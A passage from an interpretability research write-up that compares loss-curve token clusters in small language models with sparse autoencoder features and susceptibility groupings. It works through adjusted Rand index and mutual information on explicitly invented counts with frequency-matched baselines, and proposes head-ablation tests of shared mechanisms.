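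Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with features from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break down a model's internal state into many features, few of which are active at once. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80 percent of the cluster's sampled members, and found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters. Most matching features were active on less than 5 percent of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters.

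That baseline doesn't control for token identity. Three clusters of the word "and" match the same feature, which may simply detect "and". A stricter baseline would use other occurrences of the same vocabulary item.

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) measures how strongly the losses on two examples rise and fall together when the weights are perturbed. This offers another possible grouping that doesn't require dividing the model into components, but it doesn't identify which heads to ablate.

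### Measuring how well two groupings agree

A brief search found no published comparison of loss-curve clusters with gradient or susceptibility groupings of the same tokens. The nearest result is the theorem by Yang and colleagues that links similar loss curves to similar gradients. It covers whole fine-tuning examples, not single tokens, and assumes that each example has a similar loss curve in the small and large models.

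Pythia-14M would be a good place to start, because its checkpoints are public and small. Suppose a researcher has sorted 400 tokens into an early and a late loss-curve cluster, and also into two groups based on the model's internals. Half of the tokens are common and half are rare. These counts are invented:

| Tokens | Common | Rare | All | All, if only frequency links the groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
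| Early cluster, group 1 | 135 | 15 | 150 | 136 |
| Early cluster, group 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 64 |
| Late cluster, group 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 64 |
| Late cluster, group 2 | 15 | 135 | 150 | 136 |

The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of tokens. Let $T$ be the number of possible pairs, $A$ the number in the same loss-curve cluster, $B$ the number in the same internal group, and $S$ the number that are together in both. Then

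$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/T} = \frac{24{,}800 - 19{,}850}{39{,}800 - 19{,}850} \approx 0.25$$

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing a token's internal group reveals about its loss-curve cluster:

$$I = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j} \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of tokens in cluster $i$ and group $j$, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares in each separately. With two equal clusters, the maximum is 1 bit.

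Both scores are well above zero, but frequency alone could produce part of the agreement. To measure that part, the researcher shuffles the internal group labels separately among the common tokens and among the rare tokens, then recalculates both scores. Over many shuffles, the ARI averages about 0.13 and the mutual information about 0.10 bits. Only about one shuffle in 20 gives an ARI above 0.17, so the original ARI of 0.25 reflects some agreement beyond what these two frequency bands explain.

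The remaining link is weak, though. Calculated separately within each band, the mutual information is only 0.03 bits.

Real data need many narrow bands. Context length should be matched too, because both susceptibilities and learning times tend to rise with it. For clusters that contain a single token, the best baseline shuffles labels only among occurrences of that token. This would test, for example, whether asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting have different loss curves.

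The ARI can be misleading when one grouping is much finer than the other. If each of two loss-curve clusters consists of five 40-token groups from the model's internals, a token's group determines its cluster. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the maximum possible, but the ARI is only 0.20. This pattern would be expected if several mechanisms formed in each of two windows, so it makes sense to report both measures.

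Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when there are many groups. With 20 loss-curve clusters, 510 internal groups and 100,000 tokens, unrelated labels would typically show about 0.07 bits of mutual information by chance. The shuffled baseline already includes this error. Tokens that either method leaves unassigned should be excluded from the calculation, but their share should be reported.

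### Testing the match with an ablation

Even strong agreement between the two groupings is only a correlation. If a loss-curve cluster overlaps heavily with a susceptibility group, the next step is to find the heads with the most negative susceptibilities for that group and disable them together at a checkpoint soon after the drop. The researcher should choose the heads using half of the tokens and test them on the other half.

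The possible explanations predict different changes in loss:

| Tokens | One shared mechanism | Several mechanisms that formed together | Similar frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster and the group | rises | rises | rises no more than on matched tokens |
| In the cluster but not the group | rises | barely changes | rises no more than on matched tokens |
| Matched tokens in neither | barely changes | barely changes | rises as much as in the cluster |

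The second row distinguishes one shared mechanism from several. The strongest result would be for the loss to rise across the whole cluster, on common and rare tokens alike, by about as much as it originally fell. Disabling random heads in the same layers should have little effect. If the loss barely changes even on tokens in both the cluster and the group, either the susceptibilities identified the wrong heads or other heads compensated.

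Some components are too close to the output to be informative. Lžičař built small transformers with known internal steps and tested whether the correct pair of internal directions could predict the effect of an ablation on new inputs. At intermediate steps, the correct pair predicted the effect almost perfectly and beat 500 random pairs. At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct pair.

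Ablating a whole head also can't distinguish a shared rule from many separate facts stored in the same head, because it would remove either one. A finer test is to take a small training step that raises the loss on a few of the cluster's tokens, then measure the loss on other tokens in the cluster that have different correct answers. Their losses should rise more than those on matched tokens outside the cluster if a shared rule predicts them all, and should barely change if the model stores separate facts.
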